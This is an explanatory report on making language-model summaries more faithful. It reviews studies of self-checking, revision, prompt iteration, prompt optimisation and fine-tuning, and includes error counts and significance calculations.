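| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87.0% | 81.5% |

The counts per summary are estimates. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about 100 of GPT-4's judgements and agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. So they multiplied all the reported counts by two-thirds, including those from ChatGPT's judgements. The percentages of summaries in the table are not corrected in this way.

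When GPT-4 criticised its whole summary at once and then revised it, the reported number of hallucinations per summary rose from 1.55 to 2.13. But GPT-4 was told to give "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback, which may have led it to report faults that weren't there. The claim-by-claim prompt had no such instruction, so the difference in results isn't due only to splitting the summary.

The improvement from claim-by-claim criticism also depends on who measures it. An appendix to the paper gives the counts separately for each combination of models. Here "critic" means the model that wrote the criticisms, and "judge" the one that counted hallucinations before and after the revision:

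| Summary by | Critic | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 |

When the same model was critic and judge, the count fell by between a third and two-thirds. When the critic and judge were different models, the change ranged from a 23% fall to a 10% rise. A summary revised to satisfy one model's objections will score better with that model, even if some of the objections were wrong. George and Stuhlmüller averaged over the combinations for ChatGPT and GPT-4 to limit this effect. But their average for GPT-4 after revision omits the case where GPT-4 was the critic and ChatGPT the judge, so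 the fall from 0.84 to 0.46 probably overstates the benefit.

Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced chain-of-verification at about the same time. George and Stuhlmüller consider it effectively the same method and note that its evaluation focused on checking facts without a source document. It reduced hallucinations in question answering and text generation, where accuracy depends on what the model remembers and not, as in a summary, on how it reads a document.

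### Newer tests of checking

In the 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, self-correction took two calls. Each model received the document and its own draft, checked the draft for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, and wrote a revised summary. The human summaries' win rate on faithfulness fell from 68% to 64%, a gain for the models small enough to be due to chance. The result is still more encouraging than the one for GPT-4 in 2023, and it comes from human raters and much stronger models.

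Liu and colleagues suggest that revision removes uncertain content and sometimes reduces coverage. Their figures don't show a loss of coverage, since the models also did slightly better on informativeness. The models did worse on conciseness, perhaps because the revised summaries were wordier.

More elaborate systems divide the work among agents, which are separate model calls or programs with their own tasks. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) uses separate agents to select sentences from a clinical record, draft a summary, look for unsupported sentences and correct them. A supervising agent decides when to stop. Piya and Beheshti report that the system consistently outperformed a single call on two public collections, as measured by automatic scores, model judges and human ratings.

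The system also uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each earlier token as it writes, so this is not a test of prompting alone. Most commercial chat applications don't provide these weights. The selection step is also unclear, because its formula as printed would give every sentence the same importance. It divides the sum of the attention weights within a sentence by a number that, for standard attention weights, equals that sum.

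*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) shows how many errors a checker can miss. The open models Llama 2 and Mistral summarised patients' questions, answers to medical queries and conversations with doctors. GPT-4 then compared pairs of summaries and looked for hallucinations. The system did not revise the summaries, so the study tests only the check.

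The published figures imply that GPT-4 caught only 3 of the 10 question summaries that contained hallucinations and 2 of the 3 such conversation summaries, with no false alarms. Its published accuracy was 93% for question summaries and 98% for conversation summaries. But only 10 of the 100 question summaries contained a hallucination, so a checker that never flagged anything would have scored 90%. The published sensitivity of 65% averages the results for summaries with and without hallucinations.

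Chen and colleagues also used a narrower definition than this report does. They counted a statement only if it contradicted the source or established medical knowledge, so they did not count additions that were true but unsupported. The detection rate is very uncertain because there were only 13 faulty summaries, but it is a reason not to treat a clean result from a checker as proof.

Choosing the better of two summaries doesn't replace correcting them, because both may contain the same hallucination. The choice can also be unreliable. GPT-4's preference matched the experts' majority verdict in about half the cases, and in about a quarter its choice depended on which summary came first.

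### Missed errors and errors added in revision

A checker is most likely to repeat an error when it is given the same incomplete evidence as the writer. For example, if the quotation used for drafting omits the temperature at which a result was measured, a checker given only that quotation will miss the overgeneralisation. Giving the checker the whole document fixes this problem, but changing the model does not.

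Models also miss errors when they have the full text. In Yuan and Zhang's study, a GPT-based judge gave all five systems nearly perfect faithfulness scores, between 4.96 and 4.99, while the students' ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. The judge rated the extraction method slightly above GPT-5, although people considered GPT-5 clearly more faithful.

A fresh context is a new conversation without the draft's reasoning or the earlier exchange. The HaluEval results give this approach some support, since ChatGPT detected more errors when it checked each claim separately. Checking claims separately improved GPT-4's results by less than one percentage point, although its comparison prompt was different. A fresh context is easy to try, and it stops the checker from relying on the writer's explanation.

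The evidence for using a different model as the checker is weaker. The Factored Verification experiment doesn't show that an outside critic works better, because each judge favoured revisions based on its own criticisms. When ChatGPT criticised GPT-4's summaries and GPT-4 judged the revisions, the hallucination count fell from 1.55 to 1.19. It fell to 0.51 when GPT-4 was the critic, but GPT-4 was then judging revisions based on its own criticisms. A different model may miss different errors, but it may also read the document less accurately. Testing whether it helps requires human labels or a judge that took no part in the revision.

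Revision can also damage correct sentences. In the sample that George and Stuhlmüller inspected, a third of the checker's objections were wrong. A model that acts on every objection from such a checker will change faithful statements. Deleting every sentence the checker objects to isn't safe either. If it wrongly objects to "In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had no effect", deleting that sentence adds no false statement to the battery summary, but it removes the most important limit on the gain.

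The revision prompt should therefore let the model reject an objection and should restrict the changes:

> For each objection, find the relevant passage in the report. If the passage supports the original sentence, keep the sentence. Otherwise correct it using the passage. Do not change any other sentence.

The revision prompt in Factored Verification also instructed the model to keep everything else the same, but didn't let it reject an objection. Software can compare the two versions to confirm that only the sentences with objections changed, and a checker can then examine those sentences again. Further rounds probably add little, since Kirstein and colleagues found that one revision was enough in their experiments.

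### Quotations for human checkers

A person who checks a summary has to find the relevant passage for each sentence and decide whether it supports that sentence. A quotation with a page number makes the passage much easier to find, which matters most in a long report. It also makes some errors obvious, such as a claim of "no safety problems" accompanied only by a quotation about battery life.

A model's criticisms can help in a similar way. George and Stuhlmüller found many errors that they thought they would have missed without GPT-4's comments. Some summaries slightly exaggerated a finding, linked two independent results or treated the purpose of a study as its outcome. One summary reported that some family doctors secured shorter waiting times, but the abstract said only that researchers had investigated whether they did. GPT-4's criticism was that the abstract didn't give the result.

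Readers still need expertise to check a summary against quotations. They need to know, for example, whether "median life" and "average life" mean the same thing in a battery test. When George and Stuhlmüller gave similar checks to contractors without specialist knowledge, the contractors agreed on unsupported claims only 38% of the time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people without medical training had difficulty finding factual errors in the longer documents.

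A quotation can also mislead the checker, who sees only the text the model selected. "The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles" seems to support a claim about battery life in general. The display should therefore include the sentences before and after the quotation, or open the document at that point. For findings that affect a decision, the checker should also search the document for results that limit or contradict the claim. In the battery report, searching for "additive" would miss the crucial sentence, which refers to the additive only as "it", so the checker should search for "°C" as well.

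## Test and revise the prompt

Extraction and checking steps take time and may not help, so it makes sense to start with a single prompt and read the errors in its summaries before adding anything. The first version can combine the instructions that have the best evidence or are easiest to include.

### A first prompt for the battery report

The lines have numbers so that the table can refer to them:

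> 1. Summarise the report between the marker lines. If it is missing, cut off or unreadable, describe the problem instead of writing a summary.
>
> 2. Use only what the report states. You may calculate from its numbers.
>
> 3. Give the number of cells, the result at each temperature and the safety results. Add any other finding that limits these.
>
> 4. If the report does not give an item, write "not reported" and continue.
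>
> 5. Use the past tense for results. Keep their conditions and numbers, and keep words such as "may" or "was associated with".
>
> 6. Do not add causes or recommendations that the report does not give.
>
> 7. Write at most 80 words. If space is short, leave out a less important result instead of the conditions of one you keep.
>
> REPORT START
>
> (text of the report)
>
> REPORT END
>
> 8. Summarise the report above and keep the conditions of each result.

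| Line | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1, missing report | OpenAI and Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe images they never received. Nobody has tested this wording |
| 2, source restriction | In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models told to use only the document almost always followed it, but the tests covered single facts |
| 3, named items | Zorcic and colleagues got much more complete trial summaries, with older models |
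| 4, not-reported rule | Usman found that most models invent content for required fields, in tests on posts and support tickets |
| 5, conditions and certainty | Similar instructions halved overclaiming in long reports by two 2026 models. The past tense is untested |
| 6, causes and recommendations | A note on method more than halved causal claims by GPT-4.1. The ban on recommendations is untested |
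| 7, length | Weak and mixed |
| 8, reminder | No direct test |

The word limit is mostly for the reader's benefit. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, the small model Llama 3.1 8B summarised Wikipedia text of different lengths. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.80 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.63 in the last fifth for the longest sources, but only from 0.73 to 0.71 for the shortest. The experiment also tested longer summaries, but these scores are for the shorter ones, so a word limit doesn't remove the problem.

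### One change at a time

Revision needs two sets of documents, one for tuning the prompt and one held back for the final test. Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues tuned their prompt on a randomly chosen discharge note that they left out of the evaluation. Their first prompt, "Give me a summary of this note", produced a summary longer than the note, so they added "short". They then found that the output lacked structure and revised the prompt again. But tuning on a single note can only reveal errors that occur in summaries of that note. Twenty or thirty documents would reveal more, especially if they include a null result, a missing item and an awkward table.

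The procedure is:

1. Run the prompt on all the tuning documents and check the summaries claim by claim.
2. Group the errors by type and pick the most serious group.
3. Change one instruction that might prevent those errors.
4. Rerun the same documents with the same model and settings, and look for new errors as well as the old ones.
5. Keep the change if it reduced serious errors without making anything else worse. Otherwise undo it.
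6. Once the wording is final, run both this prompt and the baseline prompt on the unused documents and count the errors.

Reading the errors matters as much as counting them, because the same error can have different causes. If the summary of the battery report includes "Safety: passed" despite line 4, the application may be forcing a choice between "passed" and "failed", in which case the form needs changing rather than the prompt. If the model writes "Result at 45 °C: not reported", the text extraction may have lost a table. Golchini and colleagues read the summaries and discovered the confusion between past and current events, which an error rate alone would not have revealed.

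Sometimes one change has to include two lines. For example, the named items in line 3 need the not-reported rule in line 4.

The final test needs new documents because trying many edits makes it likely that one will seem to help by chance. Suppose someone tests ten edits that have no effect, and each test has a 5% risk of showing a difference anyway. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one edit will seem to matter.

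### Eighteen experiments on clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues published one of the most detailed records of revising a summary prompt. They ran eighteen experiments, each with 25 transcripts of medical consultations. In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote a clinical note from each transcript at a temperature of 0. Two doctors checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and looked for relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

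The doctors labelled 12,999 note sentences and found hallucinations in 191 (1.47%), of which 84 were major. The notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. The omission rate looks low partly because the total includes every sentence in the conversation, relevant or not.

These rates combine good and bad versions of the prompt, an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes, and another based on a different dataset, so they don't describe any single prompt. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes from experiment 8, but fewer omissions.

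The main comparison is between experiments 3 and 8. Both prompts banned content that was not in the transcript and told the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" when nothing was mentioned. The changes included:

- a more detailed template, with a description of what belonged under each heading
- "unknown" as a permitted status for a medical problem
- permission to leave out empty sections
- rules to include important negative findings, preserve quantities and avoid "generalising terms"
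- a fixed format for medicines, and a rule to record whether the patient had drug allergies

The newer prompt also dropped both an explicit ban on adding causes and a warning that every decision was "life or death". In Experiment 5, the model instead broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them.

| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 | Experiment 5 (facts first) |
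|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but experiment 8 differed from experiment 3 in at least half a dozen ways. They credit the style rules and the "unknown" option, but the results can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the new template. The results also can't show whether the dramatic warning was useless or whether the other changes made up for its removal.

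Extracting facts first was clearly worse. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 to 29, perhaps because the model filled in context that the short facts left out. Listing the main claims first did not cause these problems in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but those models were much newer and still had the document in their context while generating the summary.

Experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11 asked for the note in JSON, a format that divides text into named fields so that software can read it. Between experiments 6 and 11, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, while the total number of hallucinations hardly changed (4 and 3). The changes to the prompt included the same style rules as in experiment 8. Both series of prompts produced far fewer omissions after these rules were added, which makes the rules the best candidate for the cause. Some of the edits were to the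 descriptions of the JSON fields, which are also part of the prompt and need the same testing.

The remaining changes helped less or made the results worse. Experiment 14, which added a second call to revise the note, had slightly fewer major omissions and minor hallucinations than experiment 8. Experiment 15 applied the same step to a note full of errors and ended with fewer major errors than experiment 3. The prompts also differed in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the revision step. Experiment 16 used a new method for filling in a custom template and had more major hallucinations and minor omissions than experiment 8.

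All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from prompts in the company's product, so they had a commercial interest in showing that its notes could be made safe. But they published their failures as well as their successes, along with the prompts.

The mock consultations are only a partial guide to technical documents. The model had to turn scattered speech into an organised record, whereas an engineering report already has headings and may have dozens of tables. A long report also needs much more compression than the consultations, which averaged about 110 sentences, with 29 in a typical note. The lessons most likely to carry over are about problems found in both, such as how to handle negative findings, quantities and template headings with nothing to put under them.

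### Whether the difference could be chance

A simple test shows how much weight these counts can bear. If two prompts are equally good, each error is equally likely to come from either one, like heads or tails. For n errors in total, of which the better prompt made k, the two-sided p-value is:

> p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] ÷ 2ⁿ

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the prompts are equally good. Experiments 3 and 8 had 4 and 1 major hallucinations, so n is 5 and k is 1:

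> p = 2 × (1 + 5) ÷ 32 = 0.375

| Comparison | Counts | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations, experiments 3 and 8 | 4 and 1 | 0.38 |
| Major omissions, experiments 3 and 8 | 24 and 10 | 0.02 |
| Major hallucinations, experiments 3 and 5 | 4 and 25 | 0.0001 |

The published 75% drop in major hallucinations could therefore easily be due to chance. The drop in major omissions has stronger evidence, and the harm from extracting facts first is very unlikely to be due to chance.

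The test assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for errors in the same note. If the major omissions came in pairs, there would be only 12 independent events against 5, and p would rise from 0.02 to 0.14. The result for experiment 5 is more robust, because the same pairing would leave 12 events against 2, which still gives a p-value of about 0.01.

To avoid this problem, you can compare whole documents by recording which prompt made fewer serious errors on each one, ignoring ties, and putting the number of wins into the same formula. If a new prompt is better on ten documents and worse on three, p is about 0.09, which is encouraging but not enough to rule out luck.

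The p-values also don't account for the number of experiments. Asgari and colleagues singled out experiments 8 and 11 because they had the best results, and the best result of many attempts is usually partly due to chance. Even if one hallucinated sentence in 25 notes is taken at face value, the true share of notes with a major hallucination could be as high as 20%.

### Small changes in wording

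Revising a prompt can change the output even if the prompt's meaning stays the same. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) says models are extremely sensitive to minor changes in phrasing or structure. According to earlier work cited in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), larger models are less sensitive, and adding examples to the prompt can help.

An experiment on gene data shows why rerunning a prompt isn't enough to detect this. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the top 20 genes from the same list using two similar prompts, one emphasising statistical significance and the other effect size. For some models the two selections were almost identical, and for others they had very little in common. Yet rerunning either prompt could give nearly the same answer every time. The prompts differed slightly in meaning as well as wording, so some disagreement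 was reasonable. The same could happen if a prompt for summarising a test report asked for the "most significant results" instead of the "largest effects".

A useful control is to run two paraphrases of the final prompt on the tuning documents. If their error rates differ as much as those of the old and new prompts, the new instruction may not have caused the change in error rate.

Temperature seems to matter less for overall faithfulness in recent models. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were more faithful than the models' 68% of the time at a temperature of 0, and 69% of the time at both 0.3 and 0.7.

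### Automatic prompt optimisation

Software can automate the revision loop. It generates variations of the prompt, often with the help of a language model, tries them on the tuning documents, scores the outputs and builds on the best prompts. There is little evidence that this makes summaries more faithful.

*UMB@PerAnsSumm 2025* (2025) directly tested prompt tuning, using Llama 3 to summarise answers to medical questions. DSPy, a framework for building and tuning prompts, improved relevance and factuality scores by an average of 25.6% on the validation set. The scores were calculated automatically and were not counts of errors found by people. If DSPy also used the validation set to choose the prompt, the improvement on new documents would probably be smaller.

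*Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy Based Declarative Learning* (2026) reports a 25–30% drop in hallucinations for GPT-4 Turbo. But its system also looked up evidence and filtered out unsupported statements, so the drop can't be credited to better wording. The result also isn't specific to summaries.

Optimisation may be more useful for the prompt that checks a summary. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used GEPA, an optimiser that evolves a prompt over many rounds. With the optimised prompt, GPT-5 correctly judged whether a note contained an error 78.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% for an earlier specialised system. The original prompt caused many false alarms, and the new ones told the model to accept reasonable variations in medical practice. The improvements carried over to notes from a second dataset. If a summary checker raised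 fewer false alarms, fewer correct sentences would be spoiled in revision.

The choice of score is critical, because the optimiser will exploit its weaknesses. An overlap metric rewards copying, and a score for faithfulness alone rewards saying very little. "The report describes a test of battery cells" is perfectly faithful and almost useless. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, found that faithfulness scores tended to fall as summaries got longer, so they averaged two scores:

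> Balanced score = (completeness + faithfulness) ÷ 2

Averaging completeness and faithfulness can favor a less faithful summary. A summary with a completeness of 1.0 and a faithfulness of 0.8 averages 0.90, although a fifth of its statements are unsupported. One with a completeness of 0.8 and a faithfulness of 0.98 averages 0.89. For technical summaries, it would be safer to set a minimum for faithfulness and then choose the most complete summaries that meet it.

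Someone should also read the optimised prompt before using it. In *APO-DD* (2026), a study of untangling overlapping chat conversations, the optimiser was supposed to change only how the chat was presented, but it also added task instructions to that part of the prompt. An optimiser for summaries might similarly add to the prompt a fact that happens to be true of every tuning document, such as a test temperature of 25 °C.

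### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt tuned for one model often helps another, but it can also do harm. The evidence comes from other tasks:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried optimised prompts for chess puzzles on models other than the one they were made for. Of 49 such transfers, 31 improved accuracy, 16 reduced it and two made no difference.
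- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used a task closer to checking a summary, deciding whether one statement follows from another. Prompts tuned for one model changed the accuracy of others by an average of −1.4%.
- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less. A few did worse than the prompt the researchers had started with.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts with examples down to a minimum and tried them on six models. Most still worked elsewhere, but one made for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five of the others.

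Moving a prompt to a smaller model may be riskier. *PMPO* (2025) reports that prompts tuned on large models often get worse results on small ones, which may struggle with long or complex instructions. On a navigation puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.772 with its own prompt and 0.584 with one made for a 32-billion-parameter model. However, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.860 with the prompt from the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.800 with its own, which contradicts the paper's claim that prompts always work best on the model they came from.

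The tuning documents and the lists of facts their summaries must contain are worth keeping, because the prompt's maintainer can use them to rerun both the baseline and tuned prompts when the model changes. Some tuned instructions may only have corrected errors specific to the old model, and the new model might do better without them.

### Prompting compared with changing or training the model

Changing the model can have as large an effect as changing the prompt. In the experiment on overclaiming in research reports, when both models had the full documents, GPT-5.6 Luna without special instructions did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 with them. Models also differ greatly in how often they overgeneralise.

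*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) found that the prompt affected hallucination rates more than the choice of model did. Five older open models hallucinated 38.3% of the time with vague prompts and 18.1% with step-by-step ones, while the averages for individual models ranged only from 23.2% to 31.3%. But the tests were largely about answering questions, and the "vague" group included misleading prompts, such as one suggesting that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, which few people would write when asking for a summary.

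Size matters most among very small models. Lakara and colleagues compared versions of Qwen 2.5, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tried preference training, which trains a model to favour the faithful summary in each pair.

| Parameters | Faithfulness before training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
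| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Moving from the smallest model to the largest helped far more than training either one. But the biggest commercial model may not be the most faithful. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of five leading models changed with the type of document, so the choice needs testing on your own reports.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of prompting and training. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B summarized hospital notes for patients, and two clinicians labelled the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary.

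| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision by the same model | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision guided by an error detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries nearly doubled the hallucinations (p < 0.01 by the same test as before). The model seems to have learned the doctors' habit of adding facts from outside the notes.

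Preference training gave the best result. For each note, a detector marked possible errors in a summary and the model revised it, sometimes several times. The model was then trained to prefer the revised version, so no one had to write or label preference pairs. The total number of errors fell by about half (p ≈ 0.05). Only unsupported additions decreased, while contradictions stayed at eight. The smaller drop with detector-guided revision, from 29 to 22, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4).

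Revision without a detector reduced contradictions from eight to two but increased unsupported statements about medication from one to six. The revision prompt had instructions to look for missing information, including medications and vital signs, and to add it if the notes contained it. These instructions may have led the model to fill gaps with unsupported details, as a list of required fields can.

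The experiment doesn't show that training works better than a good prompt. The plain prompt was a request for key events in simple language, and it didn't restrict the model to the source or include a rule for missing information. A better prompt might have prevented many of the 21 unsupported statements, the kind of error that preference training reduced.

Seethakantha and colleagues also tested other models with the plain prompt. GPT-5 produced 36 hallucinations, more than Llama 3.1 8B, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B produced only 15. Gemma's count may be too low, because only one clinician labelled its summaries and a single checker tends to miss errors.

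Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee a low error rate. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 1,900 radiology reports about stroke treatment. Hallucinations still appeared in 23–25% of the summaries by the best four models, most often placing a blood vessel on the wrong side of the body. They didn't test the models before fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning helped.

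Training makes most sense for an organisation that has thousands of similar documents and must run a small model on its own computers, for example to protect confidential data. Most others will get better results by improving the prompt and trying another model.

### When to stop

*Decoding large language models for radiology* describes stopping revisions either when the outputs no longer improve or when a score reaches a set level. The second is safer if the level is fixed in advance and the score is measured on documents not used for tuning. On the tuning documents, another edit can nearly always remove one more error.

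The remaining errors can also help determine what to do next. If an error disappears under some wordings, the prompt is worth more work. If it persists across several wordings but disappears with a different model, the model is probably the problem. If every model makes the error, the source text may be damaged or ambiguous. If each edit fixes one summary but spoils another, more editing probably won't improve the summaries overall.

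Eventually the improvements become too small to measure at a reasonable cost. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note, so having two doctors check 25 notes cost about £250, not counting the senior clinician's time. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of faulty summaries takes roughly 860 summaries, which would cost about £8,600 to check at the same rate. Unless a prompt will produce many thousands of summaries, the money is probably better spent paying someone to check the ones that affect important decisions.
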